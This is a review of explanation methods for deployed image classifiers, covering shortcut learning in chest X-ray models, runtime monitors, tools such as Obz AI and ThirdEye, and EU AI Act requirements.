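# Explanation Methods for Monitoring, Repairing and Trusting Deployed Vision Systems

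## What can go wrong with a deployed vision system, and what is an explanation of one?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a score for each of its labels, such as "pneumonia" or "pedestrian". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, so no person writes the rule for turning pixels into scores. Instead, training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the scores agree with the labels on a large collection of examples. A vision system is deployed once its scores affect something outside the laboratory, such as the order in which a radiologist reads the day's scans. Explanation methods try to recover a readable account of why the network gave a particular score. The uses of such an account depend on how these systems fail.

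### A pneumonia classifier, from training to use

Chest X-rays are an unusually well-documented case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia and tested it on images from a hospital system not used in training. They used a DenseNet-121, a standard design with about seven million weights, and had 158,323 X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a patient-care network in Indiana. They split the NIH and Mount Sinai patients into one group for training (70%), one for deciding when to stop training (10%) and one for testing (20%), and kept the Indiana images for the outside test.

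The labels came from radiologists' written reports, which software turned into "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for the two training sites. An answer therefore counts as correct when it agrees with the report. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody verified the labels of the NIH collection image by image.

The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test group. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random ill patient higher than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To imitate screening, Zech and colleagues set the alarm threshold low enough to catch 95% of the pneumonia cases.

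### Three ways it fails

Even on familiar data, the classifier makes many individual errors. The screening threshold is set so that the classifier misses one pneumonia case in twenty, and only 28 of every 100 images it flags carry the pneumonia label. These error rates are normal for a classifier with an AUROC of 0.931 when about one patient in ten is ill. Failure prediction is the task of estimating which of those flags are wrong before the true answer is known.

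Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. It violates what Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call the closed-world assumption, which is that training, test and run-time data all come from one distribution. Their standard example is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes but the relation of labels to inputs $p(y\mid x)$ does not. This happens, for example, when a model trained on daytime pictures is used at night. Worn sensor mountings or heavier fog than the designers planned for can also cause it.

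Real shifts can involve several changes at once. On the Indiana images, the pneumonia classifier's AUROC fell to 0.815, with a wide confidence interval (0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of the 3,807 images showed pneumonia. The two datasets differed in their images, in the prevalence of pneumonia (34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.0% in Indiana) and in their labelling, since the Mount Sinai software counted a case as positive when a radiologist merely raised the possibility. With so few ill patients, only about one flag in 77 was correct. Performance can also drop within a single institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, reported an AUROC of 0.76 for a COVID-19 classifier on one dataset and 0.67 on a second from the same institution, whose collection ran almost a year longer. They also investigated the way the data had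 been split as a cause, so the whole drop shouldn't be attributed to the passage of time.

The hardest failure to catch is reliance on a spurious signal, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. A model that relies on such a signal has learned a shortcut. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives the examples of pen marks in skin-lesion images, patient position in COVID-19 detection, and chest drains in the detection of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung).

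In the pneumonia study, the signal was the hospital. AUROC is the share of pairs of one ill and one healthy patient in which the model ranks the ill patient higher, with ties counted as half. At the published prevalences, roughly 73 of every 100 such pairs in the pooled test group match an ill patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of those pairs right without using any information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues computed an AUROC of 0.861 for that rule. Their trained network scored 0.931 on the pooled images, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone.

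That pattern is suggestive. Their controlled experiment is better evidence. They assembled training cohorts that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were spread over the two hospitals:

| Pneumonia prevalence (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUROC, test images from the same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

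The more an image's hospital revealed about the correct answer, the better the model did on the ordinary test and the worse it did on the outside one. The ordinary test can't expose this shortcut because the held-back images contain the same clue as the training images.

A chest drain is the usual treatment for a pneumothorax, so an image with a drain mostly shows someone whom doctors have already diagnosed. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a public pneumothorax classifier with an overall AUROC of 0.87. Its AUROC was 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. Because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected performance on treated patients and overstated performance on untreated ones, whose lives may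 depend on detection.

A slice is a group of images, like these, that share a property and on which a model may do worse than average. Slicing by the wrong property can mislead too. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) traced much of a gap in pneumothorax detection between men and women to unequal numbers of chest drains, and the gap was no longer significant once the test set had balanced numbers of drains.

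Newer models may be less affected, but the evidence is unclear. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison with MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text, and found 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But the drain labels for the healthy patients came from another network, and three of the five images the researchers inspected showed a drain but were labeled as having none. Such errors could bias the gap in either direction.

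### Why failures stay hidden in production

Every number so far required true labels, which arrive late or not at all once a system is deployed. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues note in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024) that a diagnosis may take days, weeks or months to settle, and that paying experts to label images continuously can cost too much. According to *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), the final radiology report has been used as a substitute for true labels. This is reasonable, but if the radiologist saw the tool's flag before writing the report, the report isn't an independent check on the flag.

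Engineers therefore fall back on a runtime monitor, a component that checks a deployed model's inputs, internal state or outputs and raises an alarm. For alarms about individual outputs, AUROC again measures quality, here as the probability that the monitor scores a random failure above a random success. Many monitors only test whether recent images differ from older ones. Kore and colleagues ran such a test on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, collected before and after COVID-19 appeared. The test detected the first wave after a delay, while the classifier's AUROC, averaged over its labels, hardly changed. With windows of 500 images, the test missed even large artificial changes in the share of male patients. Windows of 4,000 worked better, but a small clinic may need months to collect that many images.

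An alarm of this kind shows a change, which need not be harmful. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. They altered the internal activations of two chest X-ray classifiers only in directions that don't affect the final layer's output, so every output stayed the same to within rounding error. A monitor of the activations raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor of the outputs raised none.

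The opposite problem is a real fault in a slice that has no name. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), of the radiology software vendor AZmed, grouped X-rays by the balance of coarse and fine detail in the image, which no patient record contains. AUROC varied between these groups by up to nearly twice as much as between random groups of the same size and label mix.

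### What goes into an explanation, and what comes out

All this leaves a gap that explanations might fill, since they can be produced without true labels. They require the trained model and a few other things, which depend on the family of explanation methods.

| Family | What goes in besides the model | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | One image and a class | An overlay scoring each pixel or region |
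| Concept activation vector | Example images of a named concept, plus images of a class | A score for the concept's effect on the class |
| Influential training images | One image and the training set | Training images ranked by their effect on the output |
| Counterfactual image | One image and a different target output | A minimally changed image that gets that output |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from many images | A dictionary of features, with the few active on each image |

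Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) sort explanations by scope in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*. Local explanations concern a single prediction, semi-local ones concern a class of images, and global ones concern the model's logic as a whole. An attribution map is local and a concept score is semi-local. A sparse autoencoder can provide local or global explanations, because each image has its own short list of active features and the dictionary covers the whole dataset.

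**Attribution maps.** The oldest recipe still in wide use comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. If the score $S_c$ for class $c$ were a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum, but close to a given image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it:

$$S_c(x) \approx w^\top x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

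One backward pass through the network computes $w$. The map shows the absolute value of $w$ at each pixel, or the largest absolute value across the colour channels. It marks the pixels where a small change would affect the score most, but it does not measure how much the score would drop if the object were removed.

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works deeper in the network. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps $A^k$, each a coarse grid that records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid's $Z$ positions to get a weight for that map, and then adds up the weighted maps:

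$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU function sets negative values to zero, so the result shows only evidence in favour of the class. Software then stretches the grid over the picture. In the pneumonia network the last grid has 7 by 7 cells, so each cell stands for a block of 32 by 32 pixels in the shrunken X-ray. The finished heatmap is smooth, which makes it look more precise than it is.

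**Concept activation vectors.** Here the analyst picks a concept, say "chest drain", and collects images with and without it. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations $z$ at some layer. The concept activation vector $v$ is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the drain side. For any image the product $\nabla_z S_c \cdot v$ tells whether a small step in the drain direction would raise the score for class $c$. The TCAV score (for testing with concept activation vectors) is the share of the class's images for which it would:

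$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{\left|\{x \in X_c : \nabla_z S_c \cdot v > 0\}\right|}{|X_c|}$$

where $X_c$ is the set of images of the class. A score near 1 for drains and pneumothorax would be a warning. The score counts signs and ignores sizes, so a trivial effect on every image also gets a 1, and careful users compare it with the scores of vectors built from random image sets. The method also tests only the concepts that somebody thought to collect.

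**Influential training images.** Example-based explanations answer with other pictures. The influence-function version estimates how the loss $\ell$ on a test image $x_t$ would change if training had left out the image $x_i$, one of $n$:

$$\Delta \ell(x_t) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A large positive value means that $x_i$ helped the model with $x_t$. For a network with seven million weights, $H$ has almost 50 trillion entries, so everyone approximates it. The formula also assumes a well-behaved loss, which deep networks don't have.

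A **counterfactual image** is an image $x'$ close to $x$ that gets a different output. The search for one typically minimises $d(x,x') + \lambda\,\ell(f(x'), y')$, where $d$ measures the distance between the images and $y'$ is the desired output. Without further constraint, the search often just adds noise that people can't see, which explains nothing to them. Current methods therefore make the change with an image generator. *RoentMod* (2025) does this for chest X-rays by combining an existing generator of medical images with an editing model for ordinary pictures, and its results indicate that leading diagnostic models may use shortcuts.

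**Sparse autoencoders.** These need no list of concepts in advance. A second, small network learns to rewrite the activations $z$ as a longer vector $a$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and to rebuild $z$ from it:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e z + b_e), \qquad \hat z = W_d\, a + b_d, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|z-\hat z\|_2^2 + \lambda \|a\|_1$$

The first equation is the encoder and the second is the decoder. The first term of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ encourages accurate reconstruction, the second encourages using few features, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Ideally, each entry of $a$ then corresponds to one concept. Someone still has to identify that concept, usually by looking at the images that activate the entry most strongly. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used such a dictionary to automatically identify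 spurious concepts on CheXpert, a public chest X-ray collection.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computes, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a viewer. The two differ most when a model is wrong. For example, a heatmap over the lungs is plausible, but if the score came from a marker in the corner of the image, a faithful heatmap would highlight the marker and look odd to a viewer.

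Some common benchmarks reward plausibility rather than faithfulness. Selvaraju and colleagues compared heatmaps with boxes drawn around the objects in photographs, and Grad-CAM missed the main object in 56.5% of images, compared with 61.1% for plain gradients. A perfectly faithful map of a model that recognises boats by the water would fail that benchmark. A better check is to cover a patch of the image, record how far the model's score falls, and compare the drop with the importance the map gave that patch. Selvaraju and colleagues noted that Grad-CAM's maps were very similar to maps made this way. The check's weakness is that a picture with a grey square in it is unlike anything in the training data.

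In the pneumonia study, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, which it did correctly for 99.95% of the NIH images. Their heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The token did influence the network, but cropping it out would not have solved the problem, because an average of 36 of the 49 image regions were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The heatmaps did not show this because Zech and colleagues had normalised them to display only the strongest regions.

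### Three uses and two decisions

Vendors and researchers propose using explanations for three jobs in production. In monitoring, software computes explanations continuously and raises an alarm when they look unusual. In repair, an engineer uses them to locate a fault and then changes the data, the training or the weights. For trust, a person looks at an explanation and decides how far to rely on the system. Success at one job doesn't guarantee success at another. For example, a method can expose a known shortcut to an engineer who has a week to study it, but may not help a radiologist who has only thirty seconds.

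"Trust" also covers two decisions. One is whether to deploy, keep, restrict or withdraw a model, and the other is whether to accept or override a single output. Selvaraju and colleagues addressed both when they tested whether heatmaps help people place appropriate trust in predictions and whether heatmaps help them tell a stronger network from a weaker one.

Whether to trust a model and whether to trust one of its outputs can have different answers. The drain-reliant pneumothorax classifier should not be used in an emergency department, where patients arrive without drains, yet most of its positive calls on patients with drains are correct. The pneumonia classifier might be useful as a first screen at Mount Sinai even though most of its individual flags are false. A decision about a model depends on its error rates across the patients it will serve, and a hospital can spend weeks collecting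 labels before making it, whereas whoever is on duty has to decide about each output. The goal in judging outputs is appropriate reliance, which means accepting them when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. A constant risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, which a convincing heatmap over the wrong answer could make worse.

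## Who proposes explanations for use in production, and what do they promise?

Developers of software for running models in production make the broadest claims about what explanations can do. Practitioners at companies have mostly described problems that explanations might help with, and regulators have written requirements that explanations might satisfy.

### Toolkit builders

Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring and explainability of models in production*, describe four tasks that begin once a model is deployed: measuring its performance, tracking statistics of the incoming data, detecting outliers and drift, and explaining predictions. They also wrote some of the open-source libraries that do these tasks, so the paper partly describes their own tools. They argue that the statistics and detectors are needed because labels are scarce in production.

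They argue for explanations on grounds of trust and transparency. They also promise that when a detector flags an image as an outlier, explanation methods "can help determine whether the model prediction on the instance ...".

In their design, each image goes straight to the model, and logging software sends a copy of the image and the answer to the detectors, so the detectors don't slow the model down. A separate program, the explainer, produces explanations only on request. Given an image, it queries the model many times with altered versions and infers from the changing outputs which parts of the image mattered. It doesn't need access to the weights, which suits companies that can only reach a model through its prediction service. The example in the paper uses Anchors, a method that searches for a set of features (for a photograph, a few patches) that is enough to keep the prediction the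 same whatever the rest of the input contains.

The explainer in this design helps only after a detector or a person has selected an image, and the quality of that selection depends on the detectors. Klaise and colleagues call anomaly detection in natural images "far from solved" and note that some density models rate images from outside the training distribution as more likely than images from within it.

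They support the promise about flagged outliers with a working design and one explained photograph, but they did not measure whether explanations helped engineers judge flagged predictions. There is also some reason to doubt the promise, because the explainer runs the model on altered versions of an image that the detector has just marked as unfamiliar. The explanation therefore describes behaviour that nobody has tested. It could still expose something useful, such as an output that depends entirely on a black border, but a sensible-looking explanation of an unfamiliar image is weak evidence that the output is right.

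Klaise and colleagues also warn that most explanation methods rely on assumptions, such as which background value stands in for a missing feature, and they recommend combining several methods. They say a main open problem is how to relate the detectors' readings to the model's actual performance. The same question applies to explanations, though Klaise and colleagues don't raise it.

### One image through Obz AI

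A more recent platform, Obz AI, is specific to vision. In *Explain and Monitor Deep Learning Models for Computer Vision using Obz AI*, Chung and Binda (2025) argue that typical production software tracks performance metrics but leaves out explanations, so engineers have no unified way to store explanations and examine them alongside inputs and outputs. Both list affiliations with the University of Warsaw and a company, Alethia XAI. Their system has a server, a web dashboard, and an open-source Python library that runs alongside the model.

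One of their demonstrations uses chest CT images from LIDC-IDRI, a public collection in which radiologists rated lung nodules for malignancy. An image passes through the system as follows:

1. The classifier outputs a probability for "benign" and one for "malignant". Chung and Binda trained it on 80% of a set of 443 benign and 411 malignant nodules.
2. The library computes features of the image. For the CT images these are 16 simple statistics, such as the mean and variance of the pixel values. For ordinary photographs the demonstration uses an embedding instead, which is a long vector summarising the content of the picture. It comes from CLIP, a separate network trained on pairs of images and text.
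3. A detector compares these features with those of a reference set and decides whether the image is an outlier.
4. An explanation method produces an attribution map with the same resolution as the image. The classifiers in both demonstrations build on vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and compute how much each patch should draw on the others. One available map displays those attention weights, another adapts them to a chosen class, and a third uses plain gradients.
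5. The library sends the image, prediction, features, outlier flag and maps to the server, which puts the small records in a database and the pictures in file storage.
6. The dashboard plots selected features over time and counts the outliers in any chosen period. A user can click on one image to compare its features with the reference distribution, and then open its attribution map.

The detector in step 3 comes in two versions. For the simple statistics $u$, the library fits a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, to the reference images:

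$$p(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(u;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

A low value of $p(u)$ means that few reference images had similar statistics. For embeddings, the library uses principal component analysis, which finds the $r$ directions along which the reference embeddings vary most. It then measures how much of a new embedding those directions fail to capture:

$$e(u) = \left\lVert (u-\bar u) - V_r V_r^\top (u-\bar u) \right\rVert^2$$

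Here $\bar u$ is the average reference embedding, and the columns of $V_r$ are the $r$ directions. A large error marks an outlier.

Both scores depend only on the image, not on the classifier's activations or the attribution map. Replacing the classifier with a much worse one would therefore leave every outlier flag unchanged. The detector would also fail to flag the metal token that revealed the hospital in the pneumonia study if the reference images contained it too. The attribution map might expose such a shortcut, but the system only stores the maps, so somebody has to open them and notice it.

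Chung and Binda do not test whether the explanations help anyone. In their photograph demonstration, the model labels a picture "golf ball" with a probability of 98.6%, and the map marks mainly the pixels inside the ball as evidence for that label. This is about the easiest case possible, because the model is right and confident and the map shows what any viewer would expect. The example therefore can't show whether the map is faithful to the model or merely plausible. For the lung images, Chung and Binda show what the screens look like but report neither the classifier's accuracy nor the detector's error rate, and they didn't plant a fault to see whether a user would find it.

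The library includes two measures of the maps. Fidelity tracks how the output changes as software alters pixels according to their importance, and compactness is a rough proxy for readability. The paper reports no results for either. Its central promise is "helping users to verify and improve their systems", but it includes no user study, though that is perhaps too much to expect of a five-page software description.

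The stored records could make a basic test easy to run. Once the diagnoses are known, an engineer could check whether the maps for wrong outputs differ from those for right ones, and whether reviewers can tell which maps belong to wrong outputs.

### What practitioners have asked for

Interviews from the same period as Klaise and colleagues' design give a more modest picture of how companies use explanations. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and Fiddler Labs, a monitoring software company, led their interviews. The others discussed how their organisations had used explanations.

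Several of the non-users worried about drift after deployment. One organisation could already compute how far each input feature had drifted and wanted to "cross-reference" this with the features that affected the model most. This makes sense for a loan model, because "income" means the same thing in every application, but a pixel in the upper left corner can show something different in every image. Applying the idea to images requires features that keep their meaning from one picture to the next, such as concept scores or the features of a sparse autoencoder. Experiments would have to show whether an alarm built on such features beats a simpler one.

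In the organisations that did use explanations, they were mainly for engineers, who used them to audit models before deployment. Bhatt and colleagues tabulate eight deployed uses, of which two involve images. In those two, engineers used feature importance to check a smile detector and small adversarial changes to test an object detector for content moderation. In three of the other six, the explanations went to people who use the model's outputs in their work, such as loan officers.

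The table also lists the criteria each organisation used to judge its explanations. All eight are mathematical properties, such as completeness, which means the importance scores add up to the output they are meant to explain. None measures whether a loan officer or an engineer made better decisions.

Organisations had practical reasons for not showing explanations to end users. Some methods ran too slowly for live use, and some could compromise privacy. Explanations also often disagreed with domain experts, whom organisations generally treated as the implicit standard. Many organisations defined success as minimising that disagreement. This criterion is risky for finding shortcuts, because a team that prefers explanations experts agree with may reject a faithful one.

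Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, several of whom worked with images. Many reported that problems appear after a model has gone live. A physician who worked on mortality and radiology models said that engineers taking on a new model first ask how to test and debug it, and how to evaluate continuously whether it is working. "And that's where your tools really really fall short," the physician told the interviewers.

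The engineers' questions were about testing and monitoring, and the remedies Hong and colleagues suggest are data visualisation, automated anomaly detection and better tools for tracing a problem to its source, rather than more explanations. That source may lie outside the model. One lead data scientist described trouble that came from reusing old parameters when integrating a model into a larger system, and called it "grueling" to work out which side had the problem. An attribution map would have helped little, since nothing was wrong with what the model had learned.

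Interviewees who had tried explanation methods were often uneasy about them. One found LIME, which approximates a model around a single input with a much simpler model, "highly volatile" because its results changed with the random seed. But several wanted explanations for the people who use the outputs. The technical head of a healthcare company reported that physicians choosing lung-cancer procedures almost always ask for a reason, and others thought that reasons matter most when the human and the model disagree.

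Nearly all the people Hong and colleagues interviewed talked about trust, and many said their interpretability work was often primarily a way to persuade colleagues, auditors or customers that a model deserved it. That goal is a reason for caution, because an explanation can also persuade people to accept a bad model. To counter automation bias, one physician's organisation has a human read each case before seeing the computer's recommendation, so the recommendation can't influence that first reading. This method requires no explanation of the model's output. The physician also wanted a framework for finding out whether explanations improve decisions.

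Neither study shows how common these practices were. Hong and colleagues recruited through acquaintances and those acquaintances' contacts, interviewed mostly people in technical jobs, and left out fully automated uses such as driving. Both studies are also at least six years old. Chung and Binda wrote in 2025 that explanations remain underused in practical vision systems, which suggests that little has changed, but they cite no survey for the claim and are proposing a remedy themselves.

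### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk, including AI in many medical devices. Three of its articles relate to explanations, and each requires less than a reader of the toolkit papers might expect.

Article 13 covers what a provider, usually the company that develops a system, owes to a deployer such as a hospital. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must state the accuracy found in testing and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. When appropriate, they must also give the system's performance on specific groups of people.

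The article's binding text uses the word "explain" once, where it requires the instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's capabilities to provide "information that is relevant to explain its output". It doesn't name attribution maps or any other method. On a plain reading, a provider whose system has no explanation feature has nothing to describe under that item. The provider must still make the output interpretable another way, for instance by documenting what a score of 0.8 means and how often such scores are wrong.

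Some commentators read more into Article 13. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* lists explainability as an engineering practice that helps meet its requirements, on the grounds that such techniques "directly provide information relevant to explain the system's output". This is reasonable advice if the explanations are faithful. A provider that relied on unfaithful ones would struggle to argue that it had enabled anyone to interpret the output.

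Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable the people who oversee a system, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation for anomalies. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias and to interpret the output correctly. In the copy of the article published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, interpretation tools appear only as an example of what to take into account when interpreting the output.

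The Act's duty on automation bias is about awareness. A warning in the manual might satisfy it even if radiologists went on accepting wrong outputs, and only trials with clinicians can show whether an explanation makes them accept fewer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises the Act's notion of automation bias as "overtrust in AI outputs", but the Act's own phrase, a "tendency of automatically relying or over-relying", covers habit as well as belief. For example, a radiologist who doubts the tool but clicks "accept" at the end of a long shift fits the Act's phrase better than the summary.

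Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* requires the provider's monitoring system to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on an AI system's performance throughout its lifetime on the market. The purpose, according to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, is to let providers learn from experience and take corrective action in time. Providers must therefore track performance, which is difficult when labels are late or missing, even if they log a heatmap for every image.

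The duties in Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. The later date applies to most X-ray classifiers.

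Article 72 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it also binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it presumably has little practical effect before those dates. According to an online commentary on *Article 72*, the Commission must issue guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. Until then, providers have no official model for such a plan, with or without explanations.

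### Safety and trust in automated driving

Guidance for driving was even less specific when *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the field and found no published requirements specifically for AI in automated driving. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, calls for quantitative acceptance criteria for each hazard but does not define them for AI. A standard on AI in road vehicles was still in development. The review therefore began with general frameworks, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, which includes "explainable and interpretable" among seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.

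Kuznietsov and colleagues conclude from such lists that explainable AI is an essential tool for safe and trustworthy driving. That conclusion may not follow, because the frameworks name a property that a system should have, and a heatmap doesn't necessarily give it that property. They also warn that heatmaps may be "fragile and unreliable", and that plausible but unfaithful explanations from attention weights can lead people to rely on a system too much or too little.

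Their review covers 84 publications and sorts the methods into five categories. One of these is interpretable monitoring, in which a model that people can understand checks the output of one that they can't. One of the 13 publications in this category describes a traffic-sign monitor that compares the attribution map of each new sign with a stored map for its class. The review describes these methods as well suited to addressing safety concerns, "but they are not designed to calibrate trust". It found no user study for any of the 13.

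A monitor can act without changing what anyone believes about the system. If it rejects a doubtful reading of a speed-limit sign and the car slows down, the car may be safer, but a passenger who never learns of the rejection has no better idea of when the system is likely to fail. Calibrated trust means that a person's reliance rises and falls with the system's actual reliability, so the person needs information about that reliability in a form that affects what they do.

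Monitors use computing time that the driving software also needs, and a monitor that is too simple or biased can miss unsafe actions. Kuznietsov and colleagues propose a framework called SafeX to address safety and trust together. A single component would check each driving module's output and answer users' questions about the car's behaviour. They sketch one version for neural-network modules and another for modules that are interpretable by design, but report no experiments with either.

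## Can an explanation be turned into an alarm that beats simpler ones?

An alarm needs a number and a threshold, but most explanations are pictures or lists. A monitor that uses explanations therefore works in three steps. Software computes an explanation $E(f,x)$ of model $f$'s output for image $x$, a function $g$ condenses it into one score, and the alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold $\gamma$:

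$$s(x) = g\big(E(f,x)\big), \qquad \text{alarm if } s(x) > \gamma$$

Engineers commonly choose $g$ in one of two ways. If they have examples of the model's errors, they can train a second model to predict errors from explanations. Without such examples, they can score how unusual an explanation is compared with those from normal operation, then set $\gamma$ so that only a small share of normal images, often 5%, would set off the alarm.

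The same method works with inputs that take less computation to obtain, such as the model's confidence, the raw image or the car's speed. An explanation-based alarm is worth the extra computation only if it catches more failures than alarms built on those inputs, or if the explanation helps someone act on the alarm.

### Heatmaps as a warning of driving errors

*Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang, 2019) was an early attempt to train an error predictor on attribution maps. Its main model was PilotNet, a small network that predicts a steering angle from a car's front-camera image. For each frame, the researchers used VisualBackProp to map the pixels that influenced PilotNet's output, and recorded how far its angle was from the reference angle. They then trained a second network of the same design to predict that error from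 the map alone. They made the training maps with a weakly trained PilotNet because an accurate model would have produced few errors to learn from.

They counted an error of more than five degrees as unsafe and measured the share of unsafe frames that the predictor caught. For comparison, they trained the same predictor on the camera images.

| Steering angle | Unsafe frames caught, using maps | Unsafe frames caught, using camera images |
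|---|---|---|
| 0° to 30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30° to 60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60° to 90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps have a large advantage on gentle curves and none on sharp ones. But Mohseni and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, and an alarm that was always on would score 100% in every row. They also left out an obvious comparison with a rule that used only PilotNet's steering angle. Such a rule might have caught many of the same failures, because PilotNet's error grew with the sharpness of the bend.

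Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, built an alarm that needs no examples of failure. They tested it in a driving simulator on DAVE-2, another steering network. For each frame, ThirdEye makes $n = 20$ copies of the image with random noise $\epsilon_i$ added, computes the gradient of the steering angle for each copy, and averages the results:

$$\hat h(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x+\epsilon_i)$$

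The averaging smooths out gradients that fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images. Stocco and colleagues call the result an attention map, although it is unrelated to a transformer's attention weights.

ThirdEye tests three ways of condensing a map into a score. The first is the map's average brightness, and the second is its average change since the previous frame. The third is the error an autoencoder makes when it compresses the map to two numbers and rebuilds it. The autoencoder is trained only on maps from normal driving, so a large error suggests an unusual map. ThirdEye then takes the largest score in each one-second window. It fits a Gamma distribution to the scores from normal sunny laps and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile.

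The test had 349 failures over 71 simulated laps. Some laps had unfamiliar weather or light. In others, the weather was fine but the steering network was a "mutant", a version deliberately damaged with a tool, for example by mislabelling its training data.

With the frame-to-frame change as the score, ThirdEye caught 98% of the failures three seconds ahead, but 56% of its alarms were false, rising to about 70% in severe weather. Even in normal driving, the threshold allows false alarms in 5% of one-second windows, or about 180 an hour, which few drivers would tolerate.

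The baseline was SelfOracle, an alarm that applies the same kind of autoencoder to the camera images. At three seconds, it caught 75% of failures with 27% precision, both lower than the map-based alarm's figures. The gap was widest for the mutants, where the map-based alarm caught every failure and SelfOracle caught 54%. This is expected because SelfOracle, like the outlier detector in Obz AI, checks only the images, not the network.

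Part of the result comes from taking the largest score in a window instead of the mean, a choice unrelated to explanations. Averaged over all conditions and lead times, this change raised SelfOracle's catch rate from 61% to 86% and the map score's from 67% to 99%.

It is also unclear what the best score measures. As printed, the formula averages the signed differences between two maps, which gives the change in overall brightness regardless of where in the picture the changes occur. The software may differ from the formula, because a Gamma distribution needs positive scores and signed differences can be negative. But if the formula is right, the alarm responds to how sensitive the steering is to the pixels in general, not to where the bright spots are, which is what a person would read off the map.

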